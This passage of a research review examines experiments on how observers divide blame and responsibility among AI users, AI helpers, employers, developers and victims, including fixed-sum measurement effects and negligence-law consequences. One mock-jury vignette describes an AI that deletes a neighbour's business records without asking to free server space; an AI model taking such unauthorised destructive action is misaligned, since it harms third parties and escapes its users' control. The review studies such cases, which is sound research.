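The result is easy to overread because any responsibility that participants took off the AI on the slider had to go to the employee. The same numbers therefore also show that people hold an AI teammate less responsible than a human one. In the first study, participants with an AI partner gave themselves 47.8, slightly less than half the responsibility, while those with a human partner gave themselves a share further below half.

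The results also don't contradict Longin and colleagues, who compared a driver with an AI assistant to a driver whose assistant was off. For example, an analyst might be fully responsible when working alone, 65 per cent responsible with a chatbot and 50 per cent responsible with a colleague. Whether using the chatbot lowers or raises the analyst's responsibility would then depend on whether the analyst would otherwise have worked alone or with a colleague.

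The question wording may also have inflated some of the gaps. In the second study, one of the three slider questions asked who should take most of the punishment. A bank has no obvious way to punish software, so some participants may have chosen the employee by default. The first study asked only who was more responsible, and it had the smallest gap.

### Freedom to decide

Nyilasy and colleagues think the effect comes from perceived autonomy, or how freely someone seems to make their own decisions. An AI can seem clever but still confined to its instructions. If observers assume that the bank's software does what the bank set it up to do, they would see the employee as the one who could have questioned or overridden a bad decision.

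The second study tested this. After dividing the responsibility, participants used six more sliders to say which team member had more freedom in planning the work, more opportunity to decide without consulting anyone, and so on. The employee scored about 71 out of 100 when the partner was an AI and 53 when the partner was human.

The researchers then estimated how much of the gap in responsibility this difference explained. Having an AI partner raised the employee's autonomy score by 17.6 points. Among participants with the same type of partner, each extra point of autonomy was associated with about 0.30 more points of responsibility. Multiplying the two gives 5.3 points, a little under half of the average gap of 12.2.

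The fourth study tested mind perception in a similar way. Participants rated how capable the partner was of telling right from wrong, understanding how others feel, remembering things and making plans. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the AI about 3.6 and the human colleague between 4.6 and 5.0. But participants who saw less of a mind in the partner gave the employee no more responsibility, and if anything slightly less, so the perceived lack of mind cannot explain why the employee's share rose.

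This is fairly good evidence against mind perception as the explanation, and weaker evidence for autonomy. The autonomy and responsibility questions used the same kind of slider, with the same two team members at its ends, whereas the mind questions concerned only the partner. People who lean towards one end of a slider may keep doing so, which would make autonomy look more important than it is. No single study tested the two explanations against each other. And since participants assigned responsibility first, some may have held the employee responsible and only then decided that the employee had been free to choose, as Alicke's account of blame would predict.

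None of the four studies was preregistered (the researchers did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance), but the results are consistent enough that a fluke is unlikely. A bigger worry is that every study was about loan processing at a bank and described the AI as a teammate. People may think differently about an analyst who opens a chatbot to save time. The studies also tested the effect of knowing about the AI, rather than of the employee disclosing it, because participants learned about it from the story.

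### A duty to check

Magni and Tang (2026) studied a situation closer to the analyst's in *The Bot Made Me Do It*. They asked 341 business students in Singapore to imagine preparing slides from a spreadsheet made by a colleague, Alex, who had help with the calculations from either ChatGPT or a friend. Half of the students got a sound spreadsheet. The other half got one with misspelled months, unrealistic values and faulty sums, and were likely to notice the errors because they had to calculate some financial ratios from it.

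Students rated Alex's responsibility for the outcome at 5.20 out of 7 when ChatGPT had helped and 4.87 when the friend had. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

Magni and Tang attribute the extra blame to a duty to check what AI produces. These tools are widely known to make things up, so an error is foreseeable, and the user can usually check the output, so the error is also preventable. Someone who passes it on anyway looks careless or lazy. Disclosure could then backfire, because an analyst who tells the client that a chatbot helped with the market report also reveals that there was a particular reason to check the figures.

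This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not really test it. Magni and Tang did not ask whether Alex should have checked the spreadsheet. If a failure to check explained the difference between ChatGPT and the friend, that difference should appear mainly when the spreadsheet was bad, since a good one gives Alex nothing to catch. The two averages combine good and bad spreadsheets, so they fit just as well with the simpler idea that a friend can share responsibility and ChatGPT cannot, which would apply to good work too.

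A better test would vary the helper's reliability. If the duty to check is what matters, Alex should get as much blame for trusting a friend known to be bad at sums, and less for trusting software that almost never makes mistakes. Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation would predict a gap even with a very reliable AI, as long as the AI seemed to have little freedom.

The paper's subtitle, which says AI use "enhances the penalty" for mistakes, overstates the evidence. Students also reviewed Alex's performance, and Alex's use of AI made no detectable difference to the review overall. The claimed penalty combines two effects. AI use raised Alex's responsibility rating by about 0.35 points, and when the work was bad, each extra point of responsibility went with a further loss of 0.27 points in the review. Together, these make the penalty for bad work about a tenth of a point larger. For comparison,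 a rough calculation from the published correlation suggests that the bad spreadsheet itself lowered the review by about 1.1 points.

*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* reports a similar mismatch between responsibility and punishment in a preregistered experiment with real money at stake. A higher responsibility rating may therefore lead to little extra punishment for the AI user.

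### Managers who feel more responsible

Managers seem to feel some of this extra responsibility themselves. Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński studied ethically questionable marketing decisions, and their employer, Poznań University of Economics and Business, summarises the results in *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*. Managers who relied directly on an AI's recommendation received more blame for bad outcomes than those who relied on a human team that used AI tools. They also felt more responsible, which made them less willing to go along with a questionable decision.

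The comparison is unusual because AI was involved in both cases. The cases differed in whether there were other people between the manager and the AI. The result therefore suggests that a manager is less protected from blame when there is no team to share the decision with, but it cannot show that AI involvement itself increases blame.

*Me and the Other*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three recruitment experiments in which more than 400 managers decided whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates. The managers took more responsibility for a possible ethical violation when an algorithm recommended using the information than when the human resources department did. There was no such difference when the decision broke no ethical norm. One suggested reason is that managers can assume human resources specialists have already considered whether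 the practice is justified, but cannot assume this of an algorithm.

If that is right, managers who want protection from blame should prefer human advisers, and some evidence suggests they do. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* cites an experiment by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (*Managerial advice-taking*) in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms.

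Other workers react in the opposite way. Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues (2025), in *It's not my responsibility*, report that working with algorithms that restrict people's autonomy makes it easier for them to behave unethically and to displace responsibility. The Poznań managers were free to reject the advice, which may be why they still felt responsible. In any case, others can still heavily blame someone who feels no responsibility.

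### Blamed more, or blamed unfairly

People often confuse two claims about the human in these cases. The first is that observers blame people more when they work with AI than when they work with another person. The second is that observers blame people unfairly, because the AI left them too little control to deserve the blame. Only the second describes a moral crumple zone, and either claim can be true without the other.

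Suppose the analyst pasted in the chatbot's figure without checking it. The client might blame this analyst more than one who had trusted an experienced colleague, and the extra blame could be fair. Now suppose the firm requires its analysts to use the chatbot and gives them ten minutes per report. If the client blames a rushed analyst as much as one who had a week to check everything, working with AI has not increased the blame, but the rushed analyst is still in a crumple zone.

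Showing that blame is unfair therefore requires a standard of what the person deserves that doesn't depend on what observers think. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) use a common philosophical standard, that people are responsible for a bad outcome only if they helped cause it and understood the situation well enough. They apply it to people who oversee AI systems, and warn that someone whose only real option is to approve the machine's choice may be there as a scapegoat.

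By this standard, the experiments contain few obvious victims. Alex could have checked the spreadsheet, and the marketing managers could have said no. The bank employee is a harder case. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants had no reason to favour either team member, so they should have split the blame evenly. But participants may have reasonably assumed that a bank expects its staff to supervise its software. If so, a larger share for the employee would be fair. The story omits who had the final say, so it is unclear whether the employee's extra blame was warranted.

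That leaves the accidents Elish describes as the main support for the second claim, and they involve trained operators with seconds or minutes to act on misleading instruments. An analyst who has an afternoon to check a chatbot's answer is in a much better position. The two situations are more alike when an employer sets a pace of work too fast for anyone to check the AI's output. Telling employees to be more careful would do little then, because they would need the employer to give them more time.

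## The case that blame moves to companies, developers and victims

An employer who leaves no time to check an AI's output seems more to blame than the employee who failed to check it. The client might also blame the chatbot's developer for releasing a system that invents figures, and other people might blame the client for relying on a figure without looking it up.

The third answer is that blame can also move to companies, developers and victims, so it is too narrow to ask only how the analyst and the chatbot share it. There is good evidence that companies get more blame, at least when a machine has replaced a person. The evidence about victims is newer and more limited, but it matters because victims who are partly blamed can lose compensation.

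### When nobody is driving

In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) gave 2,647 people a story about a collision at a busy intersection. Either a taxi with a human driver or a self-driving car hits another car and injures its driver. Participants read several pieces of evidence, such as whether the taxi driver or the self-driving car had tried to avoid the crash. They then rated each party's blame separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

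| Party | Human taxi driver | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi company | 34.8 | 68.4 |
| Injured driver | 20.9 | 26.3 |
| Driving instructor | 21.1 | Not asked |
| Programmer | Not asked | 70.9 |
| Manufacturer | Not asked | 65.7 |

Participants blamed the taxi company almost twice as much when the car drove itself as when a human drove. Once they had all the evidence, they blamed the self-driving car about as much as the human driver, at around 73 points on average, so the extra blame for the company did not reduce the blame for the car.

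Blame for the injured driver rose by only 5.4 points, and the rise may simply reflect what participants thought caused the crash. The story left the cause unclear, and participants were more confident that the injured driver's car had caused the crash when the other car was self-driving (36.3 versus 29.7). Stojilović and colleagues suggest that people may expect self-driving cars to drive better than humans. If so, participants were drawing a different conclusion about what had happened, which isn't the same as looking for a human to blame in place of a machine.

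A self-driving taxi has no driver, so the people closest to the harm are those who run and program it, whereas the analyst is still there to send the report. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) comes closer to the analyst's case because it varied how involved the human was. It compared harms caused by drivers and soldiers with identical harms caused by autonomous vehicles and robot soldiers. Participants blamed a driver more than someone who used an autonomous vehicle, and a soldier more than one who had handed the job to a robot. When the humans were less involved, or knew less about the programming that led to the harm, participants blamed them less and blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives more.

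The pattern appeared both when participants divided a fixed total of blame among the parties and when they rated each party separately. This rules out the explanation that blaming one party more left less of a fixed total for the others, which remains possible for Hohenstein and Jung's messaging experiment.

If the same holds in offices, the analyst's share of the blame depends on how much of the work the chatbot took over. When a firm's software fills in market figures automatically, the analyst is a bit like a passenger, and observers would probably blame the firm or the developer. An analyst who typed the question and pasted in the answer is more like a driver, who would probably get more of the blame.

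### Who should pay

*Blaming Humans and Machines* covers harms closer to office work. In three studies with 1,153 people, an AI system either rejected a job applicant or classed an emergency patient as non-critical. Participants rated how much they blamed the AI, its developer and its user on separate scales from 0 to 6, and they blamed both the developer and the user heavily. The "user" was the company or hospital that had adopted the system, so the ratings are evidence that people blame organisations, but they don't measure blame for an individual employee who worked with the system.

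People blamed the two organisations for somewhat different things. Blame rose most for the developer when the AI gave a discriminatory reason, such as rejecting the applicant because she was a woman, and most for the hospital when the patient died. The researchers suggest that blame depends on what each party controls, since a developer influences how a system reaches its decisions and a user chooses where to rely on it. On this reasoning, observers might blame the chatbot's developer for the invented figure and the consulting firm for letting it reach a client who would risk money on it.

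Participants who blamed the AI more also blamed its developer slightly more. Those whose written comments stressed the AI's own role rated its blame about 1.8 points higher than other participants did, after adjusting for differences between the cases. They rated the developer's blame 0.3 points higher and the user's about the same. Perhaps some of them saw the AI and its developer as one party, or held the developer responsible for the AI as a boss is for a subordinate.

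Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2023), from the same group, asked 572 people how much users and developers should pay in legal damages across 37 cases of harm by machines (*Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*). Participants expected both to pay, and developers to pay more. Earlier research on real juries by Valerie Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, may help explain this. The jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, and were also more suspicious of injured people. Hans found no support for the simple idea that jurors make companies pay because they can afford to.

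### Four accidents and a party that cannot pay

Nguyen and colleagues, whose test of the path model was mentioned earlier, mainly studied what happens to blame placed on an AI. Real verdict forms don't list the AI as a party, so they don't show whether jurors blamed it or where that blame went. The researchers therefore had 199 mock jurors divide the fault twice, first with the AI as an option and then without it.

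Each participant judged two of four cases. In every case the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the AI's user and its deployer, the company that had developed the system and put it on the market.

- **Fake kidnapping:** a fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings online. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom without calling her.
- **Weight-loss plan:** a man gets an AI-written diet from a friend, who also suggests fasting. The man ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor if he has a kidney condition, which he does, and the fasting puts him in hospital.
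- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduces long passages for other users. The publisher cancels the author's book deal.
- **Data loss:** a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website. It frees up space by deleting a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

Before judging the cases, participants learned a simplified legal test of fault. An act counted as fault only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. Participants then divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. Next, the researchers told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide all the fault again among the other three.

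In the first round, 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in almost 40 per cent of judgements about the manuscript and the deleted data, but in only 16 per cent about the kidnapping and 10 per cent about the diet. Some treated the AI as an independent party. One gave it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data without asking anyone, and saw no reason to blame its deployer separately. Another gave it 35 per cent but said it could only delete files if the deployer's settings allowed it to. Participants' views on whether everyday AI systems could plan or feel were at most weakly related to how much they blamed the AI, which fits Leichtmann and colleagues' finding about the mushroom app.

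### Why the answer is anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent

That left 97 judgements in which the AI had some fault to reassign. Nguyen and colleagues say blame "leaks" when it moves to the victim or the user, and they count this in two ways. Three participants who gave the same first-round answers about the manuscript case show how the counts differ.

| Percentage of fault | Author (victim) | Deployer | Editor (user) | AI |
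|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Participant A, second round | 10 | 55 | 35 | Not offered |
| Participant B, second round | 12 | 47 | 41 | Not offered |
| Participant C, second round | 25 | 30 | 45 | Not offered |

The stricter count assumes that the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault, much as an employer answers for an employee. Participant A moved all of it to the deployer, so no blame leaked. B and C count as leaks because the author and the editor received more blame than before. By this count, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements (73 per cent).

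But B didn't really turn on anyone. Without the AI, the other three shares add up to 85, and scaling them up to 100 in the same proportions gives 12, 47 and 41. The second count treats this as neutral and includes only cases like C's, where the victim or user got more than simple rescaling would give them. That happened in 26 of 95 judgements, or 27 per cent. (Two judgements drop out because they had put all the fault on the AI, which left nothing to rescale.)

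The range is wide because the two counts rest on different assumptions about what should have happened, so collecting more data would not narrow it. The second count seems to be the better guide to psychology, since it identifies people who looked for someone else to blame. The first matters more to a victim who thinks the deployer should be held responsible for its product, because even B's rescaling moves two points of fault onto the author.

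Both figures also combine victims and users. The victim's share of the blame rose in 40 of the 97 judgements (41 per cent) by the first count and in 13 of the 95 (14 per cent) by the second. The user's share rose slightly more often by both counts, in 48 and 16 judgements respectively.

Even the lower figure is uncertain. No one could blame the AI in the second round, so there was no comparison group that answered the same question twice, and some of the apparent leaks may be changes of mind that would have happened anyway. The threshold for a leak was also low. For an AI share of 15 per cent, a rise of more than 1.5 points was enough. All four victims had also contributed to their loss, for example by ignoring advice to back up files, which made them obvious people to blame once the AI was no longer an option. A client who had no way of checking the analyst's figure might be blamed less.

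The experiment also had no version without AI, so it can't show that victims get more blame when observers know AI was involved. Disclosure could plausibly have that effect, because a line at the foot of the report saying that the analyst used a chatbot also warns the client, who then has less excuse for relying on the figure unchecked. In the diet case, the friend had labelled the plan as AI-written and passed on its warning, and the victim's average share in the second round was 64 per cent. But the victim had also hidden his kidney condition, so it's unclear how much the label contributed.

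### What 20 points of fault cost

Suppose the client loses $100,000 by relying on the analyst's figure, and sues the consulting firm and the chatbot's developer. Jurors are inclined to assign 50 per cent of the fault to the firm, 30 to the developer, 20 to the chatbot and none to the client. They then learn that they can't assign fault to the chatbot. If they add its 20 points to the developer's share, the client can recover the full $100,000. If they decide instead that the client should have checked the figure, they assign those points to the client.

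The client's compensation depends on the legal rule. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so a client who is 20 per cent at fault for a $100,000 loss gets $80,000. Under contributory negligence, the same client gets nothing, because any share of the fault rules out compensation. Many US states use a compromise in which victims receive proportionally reduced compensation if their share of the fault is within a limit, often 50 per cent, and nothing if it is above that limit.

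The damage also depends on the client's share before the 20 points arrive. These are the amounts the client could recover, assuming that the firm and the developer can both pay:

| Client's share of fault | Comparative negligence | Comparative, with a 50 per cent limit | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 20 | $100,000 to $80,000 | $100,000 to $80,000 | $100,000 to $0 |
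| Rises from 10 to 30 | $90,000 to $70,000 | $90,000 to $70,000 | $0 to $0 |
| Rises from 40 to 60 | $60,000 to $40,000 | $60,000 to $0 | $0 to $0 |

Contributory negligence hurts a client most when jurors would otherwise have thought the client blameless, because a client who was already 10 per cent at fault was not entitled to any damages anyway.

Jurors who understood this might quietly move the fault back. In a third round, Nguyen and colleagues explained the rules to participants and showed them a calculator that turned their percentages into dollars as they typed. Two thirds of participants worked under a rule with a sudden cut-off, and their judgements crossed the cut-off in only 10 of 258 cases. One participant, under contributory negligence, cut the author's share from 20 per cent to 0, which restored the full $100,000. The participant explained that the author could not have foreseen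 what the editor would do. Another, under the 50 per cent limit, lowered a victim's share from 50 to 49 and gave almost the same explanation as before.

This suggests that jurors seldom change the percentages of blame they have assigned to spare a victim the legal consequences. The evidence is weak for contributory negligence in particular, because only 14 judgements under that rule initially assigned the victim between 1 and 20 per cent of the blame, a share small enough that jurors could easily have made such a change.

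Shifting fault to the user can also cost the victim money if the user is poor and each defendant pays only its own share. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless users and deployers of generative AI, which would let the victim collect the whole award from either one. For some discrimination claims, a Colorado law instead divides fault between developers and deployers. Joint and several liability would not help a victim who had personally been assigned the AI's fault. It would also matter less in the analyst's case, since the consulting firm would normally have to pay for its employee's negligence anyway.

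### Whether the nearest human gets any relief

Blaming the firm and the developer would help the analyst only if it reduced the blame placed on the analyst. McManus and colleagues found that it did when the human had taken a less active role. Carro and Lagnado found that adding a developer to their story lowered ratings of the human user but hardly changed ratings of the AI.

People who are still expected to step in get less relief from blame. Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, asked people eligible for US jury service about accidents in which a semi-autonomous car tells its driver to take over just before a crash. Other participants judged racially biased bail decisions that a judge had made with an algorithm's help. Participants put most of the fault on the human, ahead of the machine, its developers and the company responsible for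 it, even when the human had taken over in conditions that hardly anyone could have handled. When one human handed over to another, participants split the fault evenly.

Handing decisions to a machine doesn't always reduce a person's blame either. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports a survey in which respondents mostly held the manufacturer responsible when a surgical robot had a technical fault. When the robot made more of the decisions, opinion was split, but respondents still named the surgeon most often, even though the surgeon had little part in those decisions. McManus and colleagues' results would lead one to expect the opposite. People may think that a surgeon still has a duty to the patient however much is automated, whereas someone riding in a self-driving car never took on such a duty. An analyst whose name is on a report is probably closer to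 the surgeon than to the passenger.

The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018, illustrates how the person closest to the machine can still be blamed. In May 2020, Oxford Law Blogs (2020) cited the case as one in which prosecutors had charged no one, and argued that victims bear such losses because the law does not recognize an algorithm's actions. Later that year, a grand jury indicted the car's safety driver for negligent homicide (Avery).

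Companies also have an interest in who gets blamed. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* describes a familiar exchange in which engineers say they only build the technology and others decide how to use it, while users say they only used it as its makers intended. The analyst is at a disadvantage in that argument because the developer can point to its warnings that chatbots make mistakes, and the firm can point to its policy that staff must check everything. Whether observers accept these excuses probably depends on whether they know how little time the analyst had. In a final study, Avery found that teaching people about the problems of taking over from a machine might partly correct their tendency to blame the human.

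## How the comparison and the measure change the answer

Longin and colleagues compared an AI assistant with no assistance, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. Their experiments on whether AI lowers or raises the blame on its user therefore conflict less than they seem to. People could place some of the blame on an AI in both situations and still place less on it than they would on a person.

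The answer also depends on how researchers ask about blame. Some have participants divide 100 per cent of the blame among the parties, which can lower a person's share even when nobody thinks any better of that person.

### Alone or with a human helper

The experiment in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* is especially useful because it included both baselines. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offsetting charity. Some of them first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that argued for one of the two options. A separate group of 633 Americans then judged the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing a choice, and each point they spent took three from the person who had made it. A hundred points were worth £4, and a random tenth of the judges had one of their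 decisions carried out. These are the average amounts they spent on punishing the selfish choice:

| Advice received before choosing selfishly | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from an AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a person | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from an AI | 6.03 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether an AI or a human wrote it. The experiment was large enough that its margin of error allows for a gap between AI and human advice of only about a third of a point, while selfish advice itself reduced the punishment by about one point.

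The judges also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser on a slider from 0 to 100. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, they assigned an AI adviser slightly less responsibility than a human one, 35.7 on average compared with 37.8. This gap of about 2 points is much smaller than the gaps of 7 to 13 that Nyilasy and colleagues found, perhaps because an adviser, human or AI, only recommends, while the bank's AI was supposed to do half the job.

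Having a helper can also increase the blame a person receives. People who ignored generous advice were punished more than people who had no advice. By analogy, if the chatbot had warned that its figure was uncertain and the client learned that the analyst had ignored the warning, the client might blame the analyst more than if no chatbot had been involved.

In *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian (2024) found that the leniency may depend on who is being judged. In one of their experiments, 275 people read about Thomas or Julia, who had $10 to share with someone else and kept $8. In half of the stories, Thomas or Julia first consulted an AI adviser called Delphi, which called the split ethical. Participants judged the choice on a scale from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50. When the person was of the participant's own gender, the average rose from −9.9 without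 the AI to −0.5 with it, compared with a rise from −8.6 to −7.6 when the person was of the other gender. The difference between these two changes was narrowly significant (p = 0.03), and each group had only about 70 people.

Another of their experiments, with 587 people, is harder to reconcile with the punishment results. Participants judged a stranger more harshly for keeping $8 when Delphi had called this ethical (−20.8) than when Delphi had called it unethical (−12.9). When they imagined making the selfish choice themselves, they were more lenient if Delphi had approved (−11.6 versus −18.2). Perhaps people accept "the AI said it was fine" as an excuse for themselves, but think a stranger who asks a chatbot for moral permission is trying to avoid blame. The experiment had no version without an AI, so it can't show whether Delphi's approval made the stranger look worse than someone who decided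 alone.

### The main experiments side by side

The last column of this table gives the result for the person who had AI involved, relative to the baseline.

| Experiment | Baseline | What happened | What participants judged | Format | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hohenstein and Jung | Messaging app without AI | Conversation failed or succeeded | Responsibility | Shares of 100 | Lower after failure, similar after success |
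| Longin and colleagues | AI assistant switched off | Crash, or crash avoided | Responsibility and blame | Separate ratings | Lower |
| McManus and colleagues | Human driver or soldier | Harm | Blame | Both shares and separate ratings | Lower |
| Feier and colleagues | Own work; human delegate | Wrong or right answer | Change in pay | Human only | After failure, milder than for own work; no clear difference from a human delegate |
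| *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* | No advice; human advice | Selfish choice, no error | Cut in pay | Human only | After selfish advice, milder than with no advice; same as with human advice |
| Dong and Bocian | Deciding alone | Selfish choice, no error | Blame and how bad to feel | Human only | Milder, but only for the participant's own gender |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Human colleague | Error | Responsibility | Shares of 100 | Higher |
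| Magni and Tang | Help from a friend | Good or bad spreadsheet | Responsibility | Human only | Higher |

Apart from people who ignored an AI's generous advice, AI users in these experiments never got clearly more blame than people with no helper or clearly less than people with a human helper. We would expect this if some blame shifts from the user to an AI helper, but less than would shift to a human one. The fit is imperfect because only two of the experiments compared AI users with both groups, and neither found a difference in punishment between AI and human help.

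Even a baseline without AI can be ambiguous. In Longin and colleagues' experiment, every car had an assistant, which was off in the baseline. Participants who assumed the driver had chosen to leave it off could have blamed the driver for that. This might help explain why the driver's rating fell somewhat when a non-AI warning device was on. A car with no assistant would have been a better comparison.

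Headlines that people blame humans more than machines often come from comparing the two in the same incident. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a survey of almost 5,000 people about accidents in which a human driver and a semi-autonomous car both made mistakes. Respondents put more of the blame on the human. That comparison can't show whether the driver of an ordinary car would have got more blame or less, and the answers to the two questions can differ. People who followed selfish AI advice got 64 per cent of the responsibility, far more than the AI, but still got a milder punishment than people who had no adviser.

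### When the shares must add up to 100

A question that makes participants divide 100 per cent of the blame is a fixed-sum measure. Suppose instead that observers rate each party's blame for the wrong figure separately, from 0 to 10. They give the analyst 8 whatever else they learn, and they give 2 to the manager who approved the report. The last column turns these ratings into the analyst's share of the total:

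| Who else was involved | Analyst | Manager | Helper | Analyst's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager only | 8 | 2 | None | 80% |
| Manager and a chatbot | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 64% |
| Manager and a colleague | 8 | 2 | 6 | 50% |

A researcher who measured only shares of blame could report that adding a chatbot cut the analyst's share from 80 to 64 per cent. Another could report that replacing a colleague with a chatbot raised it from 50 to 64 per cent. Both would be right about the shares, but the observers' opinion of the analyst is the same in every row.

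This is a serious problem for Hohenstein and Jung's messaging experiment, because only students on the AI app could assign responsibility to an AI. After a failed conversation, they assigned on average 15.8 per cent to the AI, 64.0 to their partner and 20.1 to themselves. If they had divided the humans' share in the same proportions as students on the ordinary app, the partner would have got about 70 per cent and the student about 14. The partner's share was 19 points lower than on the ordinary app, and adding the AI as an option could account for around 13 of those points. With 24 students in each group, the remaining 6 could easily be chance.

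The successful conversations, in which the AI got very few points, don't settle this. Students who sincerely thought the AI had contributed a little to a failure would have had to take its points from someone else, even if they thought no better of their partner.

The same arithmetic could produce Nyilasy and colleagues' opposite result. Someone who would rate both the bank employee and a human colleague at 8 out of 10 should put the slider at 50. If that person would rate an AI teammate at 4.3, they should put the slider at 65, about where participants put it in the second study, even though their rating of the employee is still 8. Magni and Tang's much smaller effect is therefore more informative than it looks, because their students rated Alex's responsibility without dividing it between Alex and anyone else.

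People don't treat blame as a fixed quantity when they can rate each party freely. In one version of the hacking story, with the roles of the human and the AI swapped, Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the human's blame at 86.5 out of 100 and the AI's at 57.2, a total of almost 144. If a fixed-sum question had made them divide 100 points between the two in the same proportions, the human would have received about 60.

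### Giving the AI a dog and a guitar

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), the psychologist Minjoo Joo used both formats in three studies of whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have a mind, and whether they then blame someone else less. Joo based the stories on real incidents. In one, photo software labels pictures of a user's African American friends as gorillas. In others, an AI shows violent videos to children, discriminates against people with disabilities, puts high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines, or censors important news.

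In the first study, 180 people each read three of these stories. They rated from 1 to 7 how far the AI could plan, make intentional decisions, feel emotions and so on, then divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind, people on average assigned 3.8 more percentage points of responsibility to the AI and 3.0 fewer to the company. The shares assigned to the programmer and the government did not fall significantly. These are correlations, so people may have credited the AI with more of a mind because they already blamed it.

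The second study directly varied how much the AI seemed to have a mind. Its 163 participants read about the vaccines, the censorship or both. Some read about an ordinary AI program, and others about an AI with a name and a personal life, such as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. The personal details persuaded few people that the AI had a mind, since the average rating rose only from 2.31 to 3.03 out of 7. But they raised its fault rating by about two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. This time participants rated each party separately, and nobody else's rating fell. The others' ratings tended to rise, though not significantly.

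Joo worried that these stories had described only the AI in any detail, so the 101 participants in the third study read what each party had done. A company funded an AI that was supposed to screen videos for children, a programmer developed it, and the AI and a management team made the final decisions. A three-year-old then repeatedly watched a cartoon in which an escalator crushes a woman. Some participants read that the AI was Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar and can make intentional decisions. Participants again divided 100 per cent of the responsibility, and those who had read about Tony gave more to the AI and less to the company.

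The evidence from the third study is weak. Joo used one-sided tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction, and these gave p-values of 0.04 for the AI's increase and 0.045 for the company's decrease. Ordinary two-sided tests would give about 0.09 for each. A one-sided test is particularly hard to justify for the company, because Joo had predicted that some other party would get less blame without specifying which one.

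Joo suggests that companies benefit because their role is vaguer than a programmer's. That's possible, but on a fixed-sum measure, any increase in the AI's share of blame has to reduce someone else's, and a party with a large share can lose the most. In the press release in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024), Joo says that seeing an AI as human-like increases the blame it receives "while reducing blame on human stakeholders". Only the studies that divided a fixed amount of blame support the claim about human stakeholders, as another part of the release shows.

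The question format may not fully explain the different results. The second study also used different stories from the third, and it asked who was "at fault", while the other two asked about responsibility. A cleaner test would give everyone the same story and randomly assign the question format.

### When a lower share means less blame

The format doesn't always matter, since McManus and colleagues found the same pattern with both formats. Joo's results were probably less consistent because Videy did the same things whether or not its AI played the guitar. The humans in McManus and colleagues' work did less when the machine took over, which gave participants a reason to think better of them. If this explanation is right, a separate blame rating for the analyst should fall only if the chatbot's involvement changes what observers think the analyst did, knew or could have prevented. Giving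 the chatbot a friendly name might draw some blame to it without reducing the analyst's.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. In the last of their three studies, the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other, whichever was the machine. Blame depended on who had broken a norm, and people held the machine to the same standard as the human. This suggests that the gap between an AI helper and a human helper might disappear when the AI seems to act on its own.

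The better format depends on what the answer is for. A court splitting a $100,000 loss needs shares, because the payments have to add up to the loss. A manager deciding whether to discipline the analyst needs something closer to a separate rating, because the chatbot's part in the error doesn't require the manager to be more lenient with the analyst.

Separate ratings have their own problems. Joo suspects that participants think less carefully about who did what when they can give everyone a high score. Ratings can also be too close to the maximum to rise much. In another version of Carro and Lagnado's story, participants rated the human's blame at 93.8 out of 100.

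Naming other parties in a question can affect the answers even when they don't have to add up to a fixed total. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* gives this as one explanation for why people who followed the AI's advice weren't punished more, even though the AI was held slightly less responsible. The responsibility slider had the adviser at one end, but the punishment question mentioned only the decision-maker, so the judges may have paid less attention to where the advice came from.

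Comparing bad outcomes with good ones is difficult for a similar reason. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports that people in four countries gave someone more blame for a harmful outcome than credit for a beneficial one. But the paper acknowledges that this direct comparison is questionable because the study measured credit and blame on different scales.

### What participants knew and how they knew it

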